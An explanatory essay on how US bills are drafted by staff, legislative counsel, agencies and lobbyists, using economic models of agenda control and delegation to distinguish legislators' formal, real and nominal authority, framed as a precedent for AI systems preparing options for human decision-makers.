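# Staff-Drafted and Lobbyist-Written Legislation as a Precedent for Nominal Legislative Authority

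## Who writes a bill, and when a legislator's authority is only nominal

Members of a modern legislature seldom write the bills they vote into law. The US Constitution grants all federal legislative powers to Congress, and only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate may introduce a bill there. But the text usually comes from lawyers employed by the legislature, aides to members and committees, officials in government departments, lobbyists or campaign groups. In parliamentary systems such as Finland's, the government drafts most bills.

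Sitaraman (2015), a law professor who had served as senior counsel to a US senator, reported in *The Origins of Legislation* that congressional staff draft virtually everything and that members almost never write or edit legislative text. Members did once write their own, and Henry Clay's handwritten proposal for the Compromise of 1850 survives. Today's members are, in Sitaraman's phrase, "not drafters but decisionmakers" who manage a small office, set its direction and occasionally get involved in the details.

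A legislator who votes for a bill that someone else drafted may have directed the drafting from the start or may only be approving another person's choices, and an observer sees the same yes vote either way. This matters for plans in which AI systems would prepare a government's options and humans would keep the final vote. If legislators can hold that vote and still have no effect on the law, then giving humans the final vote is not enough to keep them in control.

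### From idea to statute

Suppose a House member named Hale wants every new school bus in the country to have seat belts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path her idea would take, and at each stage a different group of people can change the wording.

Hale first tells her decisions to a legislative assistant on her personal staff. The assistant writes them up, often as bullet points, and sends them to the non-partisan lawyers who draft bills in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. (The Senate has its own office.) Cross and Gluck, in *The Congressional Bureaucracy* (2020), drew on interviews with more than forty congressional staff and found that even senior policy aides do not usually write the words of a statute. The attorney who takes the request has to learn what problem Hale wants to solve,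 what the existing law is and what policy she intends. According to the House office, that ordinarily means consulting members, their assistants, and experts from committees, government departments and elsewhere. Any of them may suggest a phrase that ends up in the bill.

Hale could also skip the lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* explains that House rules do not require members to have the office draft their bills. California is stricter. Its legislature accepts bills and amendments only in "Legislative Counsel form", according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative Counsel*. In Washington, Hale's assistant might write the text alone, or take one from a trade association and ask the office to tidy it up. Burke (2025), who heads the House office, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that the office had recently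 opened its first "formatting only" track, for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. Most drafts are never introduced. In the Congress of 2023–24 the office prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564.

Once Hale introduces the bill, other members' choices matter more than hers. The Speaker refers it to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments. The chair normally chooses the starting text, which may be Hale's bill or a new draft by the chair's staff. Any committee member can propose changes, including a substitute for the entire text, and committees now often send the full House a single substitute that combines all the agreed changes.

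Members have less room to change a bill on the House floor. Most bills come up under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. Other bills usually come up under a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms for that one bill. The Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, writes the rule. The rule typically allows a fixed list of amendments or none, and its adoption can also replace the bill's text with new wording. When leaders do allow amendments, a bill can change a great deal. The defence authorisation bill for 2025 left committee at 1,008 pages on a vote of 57 to 1. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages, by Burke's count. Staff lawyers also draft amendments, and Burke's office prepared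 21,484 of them in that Congress.

Senators have more freedom than House members. Once the Senate has taken up a bill, they can usually propose amendments on any subject. A simple majority cannot cut off debate on most questions, which gives even one determined senator bargaining power. Senators often give up some of this freedom by agreeing in advance, by unanimous consent, on which amendments they will consider.

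Both chambers must pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version unchanged. When it does not, the two send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee drawn mainly from the committees that handled the bill. The conferees negotiate a compromise, the drafting lawyers put it into statutory language, and each chamber votes on a conference report that neither may amend. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the entire bill.

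Staff can change how a law reads even after members have voted on it. A small team of attorneys, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, sorts new statutes into the subject titles of the US Code, the compilation that most readers consult. Cross and Gluck describe these attorneys rearranging sections, moving some provisions into notes and sometimes adding text. Congress deliberately delegated this task to them, and a reorganised title replaces the original statutes as governing law only if Congress votes for it.

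### Four kinds of drafter

The people with a hand in Hale's bill fall into four groups, and they differ mainly in whom they work for.

Legislative counsel work for the chamber. They serve members of both parties, keep client information confidential, and answer to no individual member. The House office had 73 attorneys in April 2025, up from 47 seven years earlier.

Committee and personal staff work for particular politicians. A member hires her own aides, and a committee's chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) each hire the committee staff on their side. Sitaraman warns against mistaking committee staff for neutral officials who serve the whole committee, because they nearly always agree closely with the boss who hired them. So a bill from the chair's office may match the chair's wishes much more closely than those of the other members who vote for it.

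Officials in the executive branch can write a whole bill and find a member to introduce it, or they can help with someone else's. Agencies give this help, called technical drafting assistance, in confidence when legislative staff ask for it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, describes requests ranging from checking a draft to writing a bill to the requester's specifications. Congress once depended on officials much more than it does now. In 1941 it had perhaps two hundred professional legislative staff, and a year later Representative Everett Dirksen complained that officials tell members "what they think we ought to know and not a great deal more". Congress gave itself more staff in 1946 and again in 1970, largely to escape that dependence.

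Outside groups include companies, trade associations, advocacy organisations and academic experts. Some supply text for a single bill. Others, the best known being the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), write ready-made model bills for legislators in many states to introduce.

How much each group contributes is uncertain. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters, who estimated that 25% of first drafts came from the White House and agencies and 34% from outside groups and policy experts, so more than half came from outside Congress. Yet Cross and Gluck find that members and committees use legislative counsel for nearly every bill, resolution and amendment. Both findings can hold if counsel often start from somebody else's text, and Cross and Gluck say that interest groups often offer drafts as a starting point. Sitaraman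 doubts that counsel are quite so central, noting that the lawyers had good reason to play up their role to interviewers and committee staff had good reason not to contradict them. The new formatting track also lets a bill pass through the office with a lobbyist's wording untouched, so the office's involvement is now weaker evidence that it wrote the text.

### Formal, real and nominal authority

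*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper deals mainly with companies, where shareholders have the right to overrule a board but seldom control it, and top executives may in turn control the board. The gap between formal and real authority comes from differences in information. A boss who knows little about the options does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, because overruling it risks picking something worse. This happens more often when the boss is overworked. The paper's formal model of delegation bears directly on who controls a draft bill.

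A legislator's formal authority is her legal right to vote a bill into law. Real authority is effective control over what the law says, whoever holds the right to vote. A legislator's authority is nominal when she has formal authority without real authority. She votes, but the outcome would have been the same whatever she wanted.

Only an inability to change the result makes a legislator's authority nominal. Critics of modern legislatures tend to conflate this problem with two others, that members do not write bills and that they do not understand them.

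A person can have complete control over a text without writing it. When a solicitor draws up a woman's will, she still chooses who gets the house. Writing a text does not guarantee control over it either, as Clay found in 1850.

Not understanding a text is more dangerous. In the working-paper version of their article, Cross and Gluck write that members "virtually never read statutory text" but always read other documents that staff produce, including memos from aides, section-by-section summaries and, in the last minutes, short notes that each party's cloakroom staff write for members on the floor. Sitaraman reports that such a note may be all a member reads before voting, and that a divided party may circulate several notes on the same amendment, each with its own slant. A member who has the wrong idea of what a draft does will not ask for a correction. But she can still get the law she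 wants without reading the bill if she relies on a colleague who shares her aims and has studied it.

Even a member who understands a bill may be unable to change it. Members voting on a conference report may know every clause but have no way to amend any of them. If they cannot accept losing the whole bill, the clauses they dislike become law along with the rest.

One test of a legislator's authority is whether the law would have been different had she wanted something else. Her authority was real if it would have been, and nominal if not, whether or not she read the text.

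The test is informative when applied to whoever holds the decision at a given stage, such as the sponsor who gives the instructions, the chair who picks the text for markup, or the majority that passes the bill. For one member out of 435, the answer is nearly always no, because one vote rarely decides anything, whoever drafted the bill. The test also has to be applied to each provision separately, because members may have real authority over whether a bill passes and only nominal authority over a definition on page 40. An aide who expects to lose her job for crossing a legislator will write what the legislator would accept, so the legislator's preferences can shape the text without any instruction.

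### Two versions of the same bill

Hale's seat-belt bill can show both outcomes. In one version, she tells her assistant that she wants belts on every new school bus within three years, with federal grants to cover the cost. The assistant sends this to the drafting attorney as six bullet points. The attorney calls back to ask whether "new" covers buses that a school district has ordered but not yet received, and Hale says it should. She reads a one-page summary of the finished eleven-page bill. The law is hers, even though she wrote none of it and read only the summary, because the attorney would have changed the deadline or dropped the grants if she had wanted that.

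In the other version, Hale gives the same instructions to an assistant who thinks the mandate would ruin rural school districts. The assistant writes the text himself and defines a "new school bus" as one of a model first sold after the bill becomes law, so manufacturers can go on selling today's models without belts indefinitely. Hale reads in his summary that the bill requires belts on new school buses. The bill comes up under suspension of the rules, with no floor amendments, and she votes for it. She kept real authority over whether there would be a bill, because she could have withdrawn her support, but her authority over which buses must have belts was nominal. Existing models would have been exempt whether she had wanted belts in two years or in ten, on every bus or only on the largest.

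These versions differ in what would have happened had the instructions been different, which nobody observes directly. Counting who writes and who reads would not distinguish them, since in both Hale relied on one aide and one page. Better evidence comes from cases where a drafter and a legislator wanted different things, or where the legislator changed her mind and the text either changed accordingly or did not.

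## How control of the draft turns into control of the outcome

Hale did not know that her assistant had exempted existing bus models from her seat-belt bill. Even if she had found out on the day of the vote, she would have had to choose between his bill and no bill, because the procedure barred amendments. Economists and political scientists have modelled the legislator's lack of information and the bar on amendments separately, and the main results are simple enough to work through by hand. Some of the models also explain why legislators may be right to let someone else write the text.

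### The take-it-or-leave-it vote

In this example, school-bus rules fall on a scale from 0, where no bus needs seat belts, to 10, where every bus on the road must have them immediately. Existing law is at 2. Hale wants 5, and her vote decides the result. The drafter, a committee chair, wants 9. Each prefers a law closer to their own number.

If Hale can amend the bill freely, she moves it to 5, whatever the chair wrote. If she can only vote yes or no, she compares the bill with existing law, which is three steps below what she wants, so she will accept anything up to three steps above. The chair writes 8 and she votes for it. (At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and the usual convention is that she votes yes. A bill at 7.9 would win her over for certain.)

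The chair does even better when the alternative to the bill is worse for Hale. If the present rules expire this month, a no vote takes the law to 0. Hale would then accept anything up to 10, so the chair can write 9.

| Existing law | Highest bill Hale would accept | Law after a take-it-or-leave-it vote | Law if she can amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
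| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and if the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law fixes in advance. They assumed the official wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what each voter would accept. Under those assumptions, the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved.

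Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one, provided a new one is worth building at all. But in a take-it-or-leave-it vote, the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay to replace it. If it is bad enough, they will approve a project that every one of them would have preferred to be cheaper.

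This is why bills that must pass favour their drafters, and why some attempts to control officials can backfire. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, Congress was considering a plan to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. They warned that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen any agency whose work a majority was unwilling to lose, especially if overworked committees stopped examining its requests closely. A fallback above zero would restrain spending better.

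Hale's authority in these examples is sometimes more than nominal. When existing law is at 2, she gets 8 if she wants 5 but only 6 if she wants 4, so her preference still affects the law even though she cannot change the text. When existing law is at 0, she gets 9 if she wants anything from 4.5 to 10, so her preference makes no difference over more than half the scale. How much authority a yes-or-no vote carries depends heavily on what happens if the answer is no.

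Romer and Rosenthal cautioned that legislatures differ from referendums because legislators can trade votes, form coalitions and write alternatives. If Hale can defeat the chair's bill on Monday and bring up her own on Tuesday, her real fallback is close to 5 and the chair's advantage nearly disappears. An aide or a lobbyist who writes a bill at 9 still needs a chair or party leader to bring it to the floor and block amendments.

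### When the drafter knows more

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the person in charge can change anything she likes, but may not know what to change it to. Hale, the principal, and her drafter, the agent, each look into the possible bills. Hale finds the one that suits her best with probability *E*, and the drafter finds the one that suits him best with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder. If Hale finds her favourite, she picks it. If only the drafter finds his, she approves it. If neither does, there is no bill. The drafter therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

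Suppose Hale is busy and *E* is 0.1, while the drafter works full time on the subject and *e* is 0.9. The drafter then has real authority in (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81%, of cases. If Hale studies the subject until *E* is 0.5 and the drafter works as hard as before, the drafter's share falls to 45%.

But he will probably not work as hard as before. He prepares proposals for the chance to see them adopted, and his work now affects the outcome only in the half of cases where Hale has not made up her own mind. In the model, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, which has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. If the burden of each extra bit of effort rises in proportion to *e*, *e* also falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

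Whether Hale is better off depends on how closely the drafter's aims match hers. On a scale where her favourite bill scores 100 and no bill scores 0, the last two rows of this table show what she can expect if the drafter's favourite is worth 90 to her on average, and if it is worth only 50. The figures are illustrative and don't include the value of her time.

| | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
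|---|---|---|---|
| Hale chooses the bill | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| The drafter chooses it | 81% | 45% | 25% |
| No bill | 9% | 5% | 25% |
| Value to Hale, his favourite worth 90 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 72.5 |
| Value to Hale, his favourite worth 50 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 62.5 |

If the drafter nearly shares Hale's aims, supervising him closely lowers her expected value from 82.9 to 72.5, because he works less hard. Close supervision helps her if he often wants something else, and in this example she breaks even when his favourite is worth about 71 to her. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss can even benefit from having slightly too many subordinates, because being visibly overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable.

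The argument applies to a drafter whose job is to come up with ideas. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everybody knows in advance what misconduct looks like and closer checks improve behaviour. Hale's assistant is a case of the second kind. She had told him to cover every new bus, and he would have had less reason to write his definition if he had expected her to compare it with that instruction. But a committee aide who has to work out how to make school buses safer needs to come up with ideas, and a chair who redoes all his work may end up with fewer good proposals.

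The model also assumes that the drafter's preferred bill is never worse for Hale than no bill. When it might be, her veto becomes more useful. She can withhold approval until the drafter shows her evidence that rules out the harmful options, and so learn about a subject she has not studied. That takes time, though, and in a version of the model with a deadline, the principal investigates less the more urgent the decision is. Aghion and Tirole compare her to an outside member of a thesis jury who waits for the finished document and then has little choice but to pass it.

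### What it costs to check a bill

A legislator gains from reading a bill only if it contains something she would object to and she can do something about it. Reading therefore pays only when

chance of a bad clause × loss it would cause × chance that finding it changes the result > cost of reading.

Suppose a 1,000-page bill has a 0.3 chance of containing a bad clause. Hale would give up 100 hours of work to keep such a clause out of the law, and if she found it she would have a 0.05 chance of getting it removed. Reading the bill is then worth 0.3 × 100 × 0.05, or 1.5 hours of her time, but at two minutes a page it would take about 33 hours. These numbers are invented, but even with quite different ones, a conscientious member would leave the bill unread and spend the time on something else.

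The 0.05 is low because other members also have a say and the procedure may allow no amendments by the time a bill reaches the floor. Even if Hale were certain of getting the clause removed, reading would be worth only 30 hours, still less than the time it takes. With these numbers, reading every page is not worth an individual member's time under any procedure.

Shorter checks can be worthwhile if they come early. Suppose an aide could catch half of all bad clauses by spending one hour on the definitions and effective dates. That hour is worth 45 minutes on the floor, where the chance of fixing the problem is 0.05, and seven and a half hours in a committee markup, where the chance might be 0.5.

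Members can also share the work. Suppose twenty members would each lose the equivalent of 100 hours from the same clause, and one of them sits on the committee with an even chance of fixing it. Her reading of the whole bill is worth 0.3 × 2,000 × 0.5, or 300 hours, to the group and takes her 33 hours. Her own share of the benefit is only 15 hours, so she will do it only if the others give her something in return, perhaps by following her lead on the subject or backing her for a better committee seat. Aghion and Tirole find the same temptation to free-ride when several owners share the benefit of supervising one manager. Adding owners usually reduces total supervision, unless the burden on each owner rises very steeply as that owner supervises more.

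Drafters are also more likely to insert a bad clause where they expect nobody to read it. But if the penalty for getting caught is heavy, occasional checks can protect a legislator even from clauses she never looks for, by deterring drafters from writing them.

### Why a legislature may choose to defer

The majority in the US House adopts the rules that stop it from amending bills. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) ask why it does so. They trace the practice to the late nineteenth century, when the House began suspending the rules to pass major bills without amendment or debate. Until then, it had suspended the rules mostly to take up business out of order.

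Their answer is that amendments can remove a committee's reason to learn anything. In their model, the outcome of a law depends on the policy Congress chooses and on something unknown. Farm income, for instance, depends on subsidies and on what farmers earn from other sources. A committee can work to find out the unknown part, but it wants farm income to end up higher than the House does. Under an open rule, which allows amendments, the House listens to the committee and then writes whatever it likes. The committee always wants the House to think farmers are poorer than they are, so the House discounts what the committee tells it. The committee then gains little from expertise and often does not acquire any.

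If the unknown part is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the committee wants an outcome 10 points higher than the House does, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas imply that the House can learn at most whether the true value is above or below 70 from the committee's bill. Knowing this cuts the typical error in the law from about 29 points to about 18. If the committee wants an outcome 25 points higher than the House does, the House learns nothing from the bill.

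Under a closed rule, the House must take the committee's bill or keep existing law. Suppose existing law is where an uninformed House would leave it, and the committee again wants 10 points more than the House. If the figure is below 20 or above 60, the House can infer it exactly from the bill, and the law comes out 10 points higher than the House would like. The House accepts this because keeping existing law would be worse. When the figure is 80, for example, existing law would miss the House's target by 30 points. The committee gets part of what it wants, which gives it a reason to do the research, and the House gets a law based on that research. Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that a majority will often prefer to restrict its own power to amend bills, as long as the committee's preferences are not extremely different from its own and expertise is not too hard to acquire.

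Romer and Rosenthal's voters face the same kind of vote and do badly. The main difference is that they already know what every option would do, so an official who controls the proposal has nothing to teach them. Members of Congress know much less, so the advantage a committee takes may be a fair exchange for its knowledge. The majority also keeps real authority over the arrangement, since it chose the closed rule and can choose an open one next time.

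Laboratory evidence only partly supports this argument. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants played a legislature and two informed committee members, one wanting a higher policy than the legislature and the other a lower one. The biased members still passed on useful information, though less when their biases were larger. But the legislature did better under the open rule, and closed rules did not lead to better-informed decisions. The legislature often ignored both recommendations when they conflicted, and it did no better with two advisers than with one. The experiment tested a later, two-member version of the theory. It also gave members their information, so it could not show whether a closed rule encourages a committee to do research, which is a large part of the 1987 argument.

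Committees get much of their information from lobbyists, who have aims of their own. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* adds a lobbyist to a model of a legislature and its committee, and finds that the legislature can sometimes do best by appointing a committee that does not share its views.

### Lobbying as free labour

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if lobbying worked by buying votes or changing minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain that members support many more causes than they have time to work on. A lobbyist gives a sympathetic member free research, political intelligence and labour, including help with writing bills and amendments, and the member then does more of what she already wanted to do.

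Suppose Hale's office has 100 hours a week for legislation and spends 20 of them on bus safety. A bus safety lobbyist saves it 10 hours by writing a speech that Hale was going to give anyway. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, bus safety gains two hours and other issues gain eight. A colleague who devotes 60% of her time to bus safety would put six of the ten hours into it, so the lobbyist gains more by helping her. Hall and Deardorff predict that groups will lobby their strongest allies most, undecided members seldom and opponents not at all.

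Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the help is useful only if the member's own staff work on the issue too. Suppose a legislator named Hale has 100 staff hours to divide among issues, and a lobbyist supplies one hour for every hour her staff spend on bus safety. Hale might raise her staff's time on bus safety from 20 hours to 30, because each of those hours now yields two hours of work. Bus safety then gets 60 hours of work, and everything else drops from 80 to 70. Hale's views haven't changed, but causes with no lobbyist get less of her staff's time. As Hall and Deardorff write, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised," because well-funded groups can afford more of this help than others.

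Hall and Deardorff consider the evidence for vote buying weak. One of the more careful studies they cite found that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only $180, which would mean legislators sold their votes for almost nothing. Groups with no money to contribute also get meetings, which makes little sense if access is for sale. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, mainly when a public vote is close and a member does not care much either way.

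Recent evidence on US tariffs fits their account. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, reasoned that if lobbying strengthens the legislators who receive it, other industries in their districts should benefit too. In data from 1989 to 2016, industries located alongside others with strong reasons to lobby received higher tariffs. A two-standard-deviation increase in their measure of this overlap was associated with a rise of 17% or 24% of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. Estimates were similar when they used only changes caused by redistricting. Legislators whose local industries wanted many small tariff exemptions also sponsored more exemptions for other industries, which suggests that help on one subject frees up time for others. Serlin and You had to infer who lobbied whom from lobbyists' campaign donations, and they studied legislators' influence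 over tariffs, so their results provide little evidence about who wrote the text.

On this account, outsiders who help with a bill amplify a legislator's aims without replacing them. This requires the two sides to agree, and Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that allies who share an objective may still differ over the particular policy. Such differences matter in drafting. A belt manufacturer may share Hale's wish for belts on every new bus and still define "seat belt" so that only its own patented design qualifies. Hale would object if she noticed, but she has even less reason to read an ally's draft closely than a stranger's.

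### Telling the accounts apart

A member who introduces a lobby group's model bill word for word may be saving time on a law she wants, or she may not know what it does. The wording is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence other than the bill's text.

What members knew when they voted is a useful clue to why a clause passed. If they could only accept or reject the whole bill, some will have complained about the clause beforehand and voted for the bill anyway. If they missed the clause because checking the bill took too much work, they will be surprised afterwards, and may repeal it quickly once a newspaper has done that work for them.

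A drafter who exploits take-it-or-leave-it votes should get more when the consequences of a no vote are worse. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this with Oregon's school districts. Each district could raise a certain amount without a vote, and the law calculated this fallback from the district's finances in 1916, plus 6% a year. For some districts it was zero. If officials were exploiting the fallback, districts with a low 1916 base should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one, whereas the base should make no difference if voters were getting the budget they wanted.

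Where the drafter's advantage is knowledge, the text should move towards the legislator's wishes as she learns more, even if the voting procedure stays the same. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often she overrules her drafter can be a misleading measure of his influence. A drafter who expects to lose will not make the proposal, so a legislator who never overrules her staff may have either complete control or none. They suggest also looking at whom outsiders court. If lobbyists on bus safety would rather have an hour with Hale's assistant than with Hale, they probably think the assistant decides.

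The influence of outside groups is easiest to see when their help stops or comes from someone else. A member who was only receiving free labour should then do less on the issue but keep the same position. If her position changes when her drafter does, the drafter was supplying the aim as well as the words.

Some evidence supports Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument that the House defers to committees to get better information. Using House roll-call votes, *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) finds that the more biased a bill's sponsor, the less likely the bill was to come up under a closed rule. A majority with that motive should behave this way, since it would most want to be able to amend bills from extreme sponsors. If closed rules were mainly used to force through bills that most members disliked, bills from more biased sponsors should be more likely to get them. But majority-party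 leaders largely decide which bills get a closed rule, and they may simply be more willing to protect the bills of members who vote as they do.

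## Drafting lawyers and committee staff inside the legislature

Hale's assistant, who wrote an exemption against her instructions, would be unusual in Congress, where most aides try to give the member what she wants. A more common problem is that the member has told them very little about what she wants. A request for "belts on new school buses, with federal help for the cost" leaves dozens of points open, and somebody has to settle each of them before it can become law. How far the law is the member's own depends on which of those points her staff bring back to her.

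### Which choices reach the member

Hale's assistant makes the first choices about the second half of her request, the federal help. He decides which experts to phone and what to put in his memo, and Hale picks from the options he lists. If he has never heard of a loan programme that could pay for belts, she will not consider a loan.

The attorney in the Office of the Legislative Counsel then needs a legal form for the money. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) reports that Wade Ballou, who ran the House office from 2016 to 2024, named the choice between a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant" as the kind of nuance that AI tools miss. Human aides miss it too. For Hale, the choice determines who gets the money. A public school district pays no federal income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would be worth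 nothing to it, while a private company that runs buses under contract could claim the credit in full. A grant could reach the district, but usually only if Congress also appropriates the funds.

Definitions can matter just as much. If the bill offers grants to "States" and defines a state as one of the fifty, Washington DC and tribal nations get nothing. A person who works with the office gave this example in the reporting behind The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. A careful attorney will ask Hale's assistant about both points. The assistant may well take the first to Hale, because it affects what she will announce, and settle the second himself on the phone, so she will probably never learn that it came up.

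If the committee chair takes up school buses, the chair's lawyers decide how much of Hale's text to keep and which other members' bills to fold in. If Hale sits on the committee, she sees their version at or shortly before the markup and can object. If she does not, she may see it only when it is on its way to the floor. These lawyers also write most of the committee report, which explains the bill to other members and, later, to agencies and courts. When several committees share a subject, each writes its own part. According to Bressman and Gluck, the committees generally do not communicate with one another while drafting, so "school bus" in the transport part of a statute may not cover the same vehicles as "school bus" in the tax part. Judges who assume that a word keeps one meaning throughout such a statute are treating it as the work of a single author, although different committees wrote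 its parts.

Staff then negotiate with the other party's staff and eventually with the Senate's. If the two sides cannot agree on whether the rule should cover buses that a district has ordered but not received, their staff can leave the point vague and let the Department of Transportation decide, which is an ordinary way to finish a bill. Of the drafters whom Bressman and Gluck interviewed, 99% said that the need for consensus produces ambiguities in legislation, 93% blamed the technical or complex nature of the subject, and 77% said that drafters sometimes do not know the best answer. Drafters also know that courts try to give every word in a statute a separate meaning, but they will still name the same thing twice if a political ally wants its own phrase in the bill.

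Hale would recognise a dispute over buses on order, and her staff would probably bring it to her. She is less likely to notice a phrase such as "in consultation with", which drafters use to signal that one of several agencies should take the lead. Even a member who read every line of the bill might easily mistake it for politeness between departments.

Legislative counsel turn the agreed terms into final text. The statute that sets the House office's duties, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 2 The Congress*, also lets the member who controls debate time on a bill ask for up to two of the office's staff on the floor to advise her and, where feasible, her colleagues. A member who knows what to ask can therefore often consult an expert on the text at the last moment.

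### What 137 drafters told their interviewers

Most of what scholars know about these choices comes from the people who make them. An early study by Victoria Nourse and Jane Schacter, published in 2002, drew on accounts from eighteen staff, sixteen of them lawyers for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Their accounts ranged from careful drafting by several aides to text written at the last minute on the Senate floor. But that committee has unusually many lawyers, and the sample was too small for much quantitative analysis.

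Bressman and Gluck set out to do the same on a larger scale. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they asked 137 congressional staff the same 171 questions, mostly in person but in 41 cases by telephone. Respondents added more than 4,000 remarks to their answers. Of these staff, 54 worked for Democrats, 52 for Republicans and 31 for neither. They came in nearly equal numbers from the House and Senate and covered 26 committees. No public list shows which of Congress's roughly 6,100 staff draft laws, so Bressman and Gluck focused on the group of about 650 lawyers who work for committees or in the two legislative counsel offices.

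Bressman and Gluck concluded that legislative counsel write much of the wording of statutes, while political staff spend more of their drafting effort on committee reports. Members can hold the political staff to account more easily than legislative counsel, who answer to no particular member. A judge who distrusts committee reports because unelected staff wrote them, and relies on the statute's text instead, may therefore be relying on words written by people further from the members than the staff who wrote the reports.

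The arrangement helps members because legislative counsel have no policy of their own to push. Hale's attorney, for example, has no reason to prefer a tax credit to a grant. But an attorney who misunderstands Hale can still draft the bill incorrectly, and her aide may understand the finished wording no better than she does.

Bressman and Gluck's sample may make legislative counsel look more central than they are. The two researchers sought out counsel through the heads of their offices because scholars had neglected them, and 28 of the 137 respondents, or one in five, came from those offices. That gives some support to Sitaraman's suspicion that the lawyers exaggerated their own importance. The sample includes hardly any personal aides, who frame the first request, and it was not designed to capture leadership aides, who matter most when party leaders bypass the committees and assemble a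 large package themselves. Respondents did say that these irregular procedures affect how consistent a statute's wording is, as Bressman and Gluck reported in their second article. But the survey provides little evidence of how leadership staff choose words beyond what committee staff and counsel have seen of them.

Respondents often agreed by margins too wide for sampling error alone to explain. More than 70% gave the same answer to 46 of the questions, and more than 90% did so on 25. But the respondents were volunteers, and patchy data on age and education suggest that they were older than a random selection of committee lawyers and had attended higher-ranked law schools. If anything, the survey probably overrepresents the more careful members of the profession.

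The weakest evidence in Bressman and Gluck's study concerns whether staff are loyal to members. Judges have long worried that aides slip provisions past members, and Bressman and Gluck noted that nobody had ever tested whether staff are accountable. They concluded that the worry appears unfounded, but they based this on interviews with the staff themselves. They chose not to interview members, partly because few would have agreed and partly because members do not write statutory text. That suited their main purpose of learning whether drafters know the rules courts use to interpret statutes, but it left out the members, who could have said whether the finished bills were what they had asked for.

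### Manning's objection

One obvious objection to such a survey is that the aide who chose a word may have meant something different by it than the members who voted for it. Manning, in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes this objection but sets it aside because he thinks a deeper one remains even if staff know their members' minds perfectly.

Manning argues that a body with hundreds of members has no single intention about the hard questions that end up in court. Schools of legal interpretation that agree on little else share this premise. Somebody therefore has to decide what will count as Congress's decision, and no fact about drafting can settle that. Suppose interviews show that members learn about bills from committee reports and seldom from the text. One reader might conclude that the report is the true record of the deal, while another could reply that members still chose to vote for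 the text. Deciding who is right requires a view of what legislative power is for, which a survey of staff cannot provide.

Bressman and Gluck concede much of this. By the end of their second article, they doubt that a judge can ever succeed as Congress's faithful agent by working from fine details of wording, and they consider approaches that depend less on how Congress works. But they disagree with Manning about whether facts about drafting matter. Judges defend many of their rules by claiming that Congress drafts with those rules in mind, and a survey can check that claim.

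Most of Manning's objection does not apply to the question of who holds real authority, because that question usually concerns the wishes of one person, such as a sponsor or a committee chair. The objection does apply when the decision belongs to a majority and nobody outside the staff ever considered the clause. The majority then has no wish for the drafter to follow or betray, so the drafter decides what the law is without usurping anything.

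### When the words came after the questions

In tax law, Congress once brought more of these choices to members before anyone drafted the statute. Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky interviewed government tax lawyers for a 2019 article, and TaxProf Blog summarises what they heard about the older system. The House's tax committee, Ways and Means, held a "conceptual markup", in which members worked with non-partisan experts from the Joint Committee on Taxation and decided on policies without a bill in front of them. Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives. He and his colleague John Buckley wrote the statute only after that.

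Members have more control when they settle the policy before anyone drafts the text. In a conceptual markup, they debate, in language they understand, what should happen to taxpayers, and the drafter then writes text to match their decisions. If the text comes first, whoever wrote it has already made those decisions, and a member who disagrees with one has to find it before she can change it.

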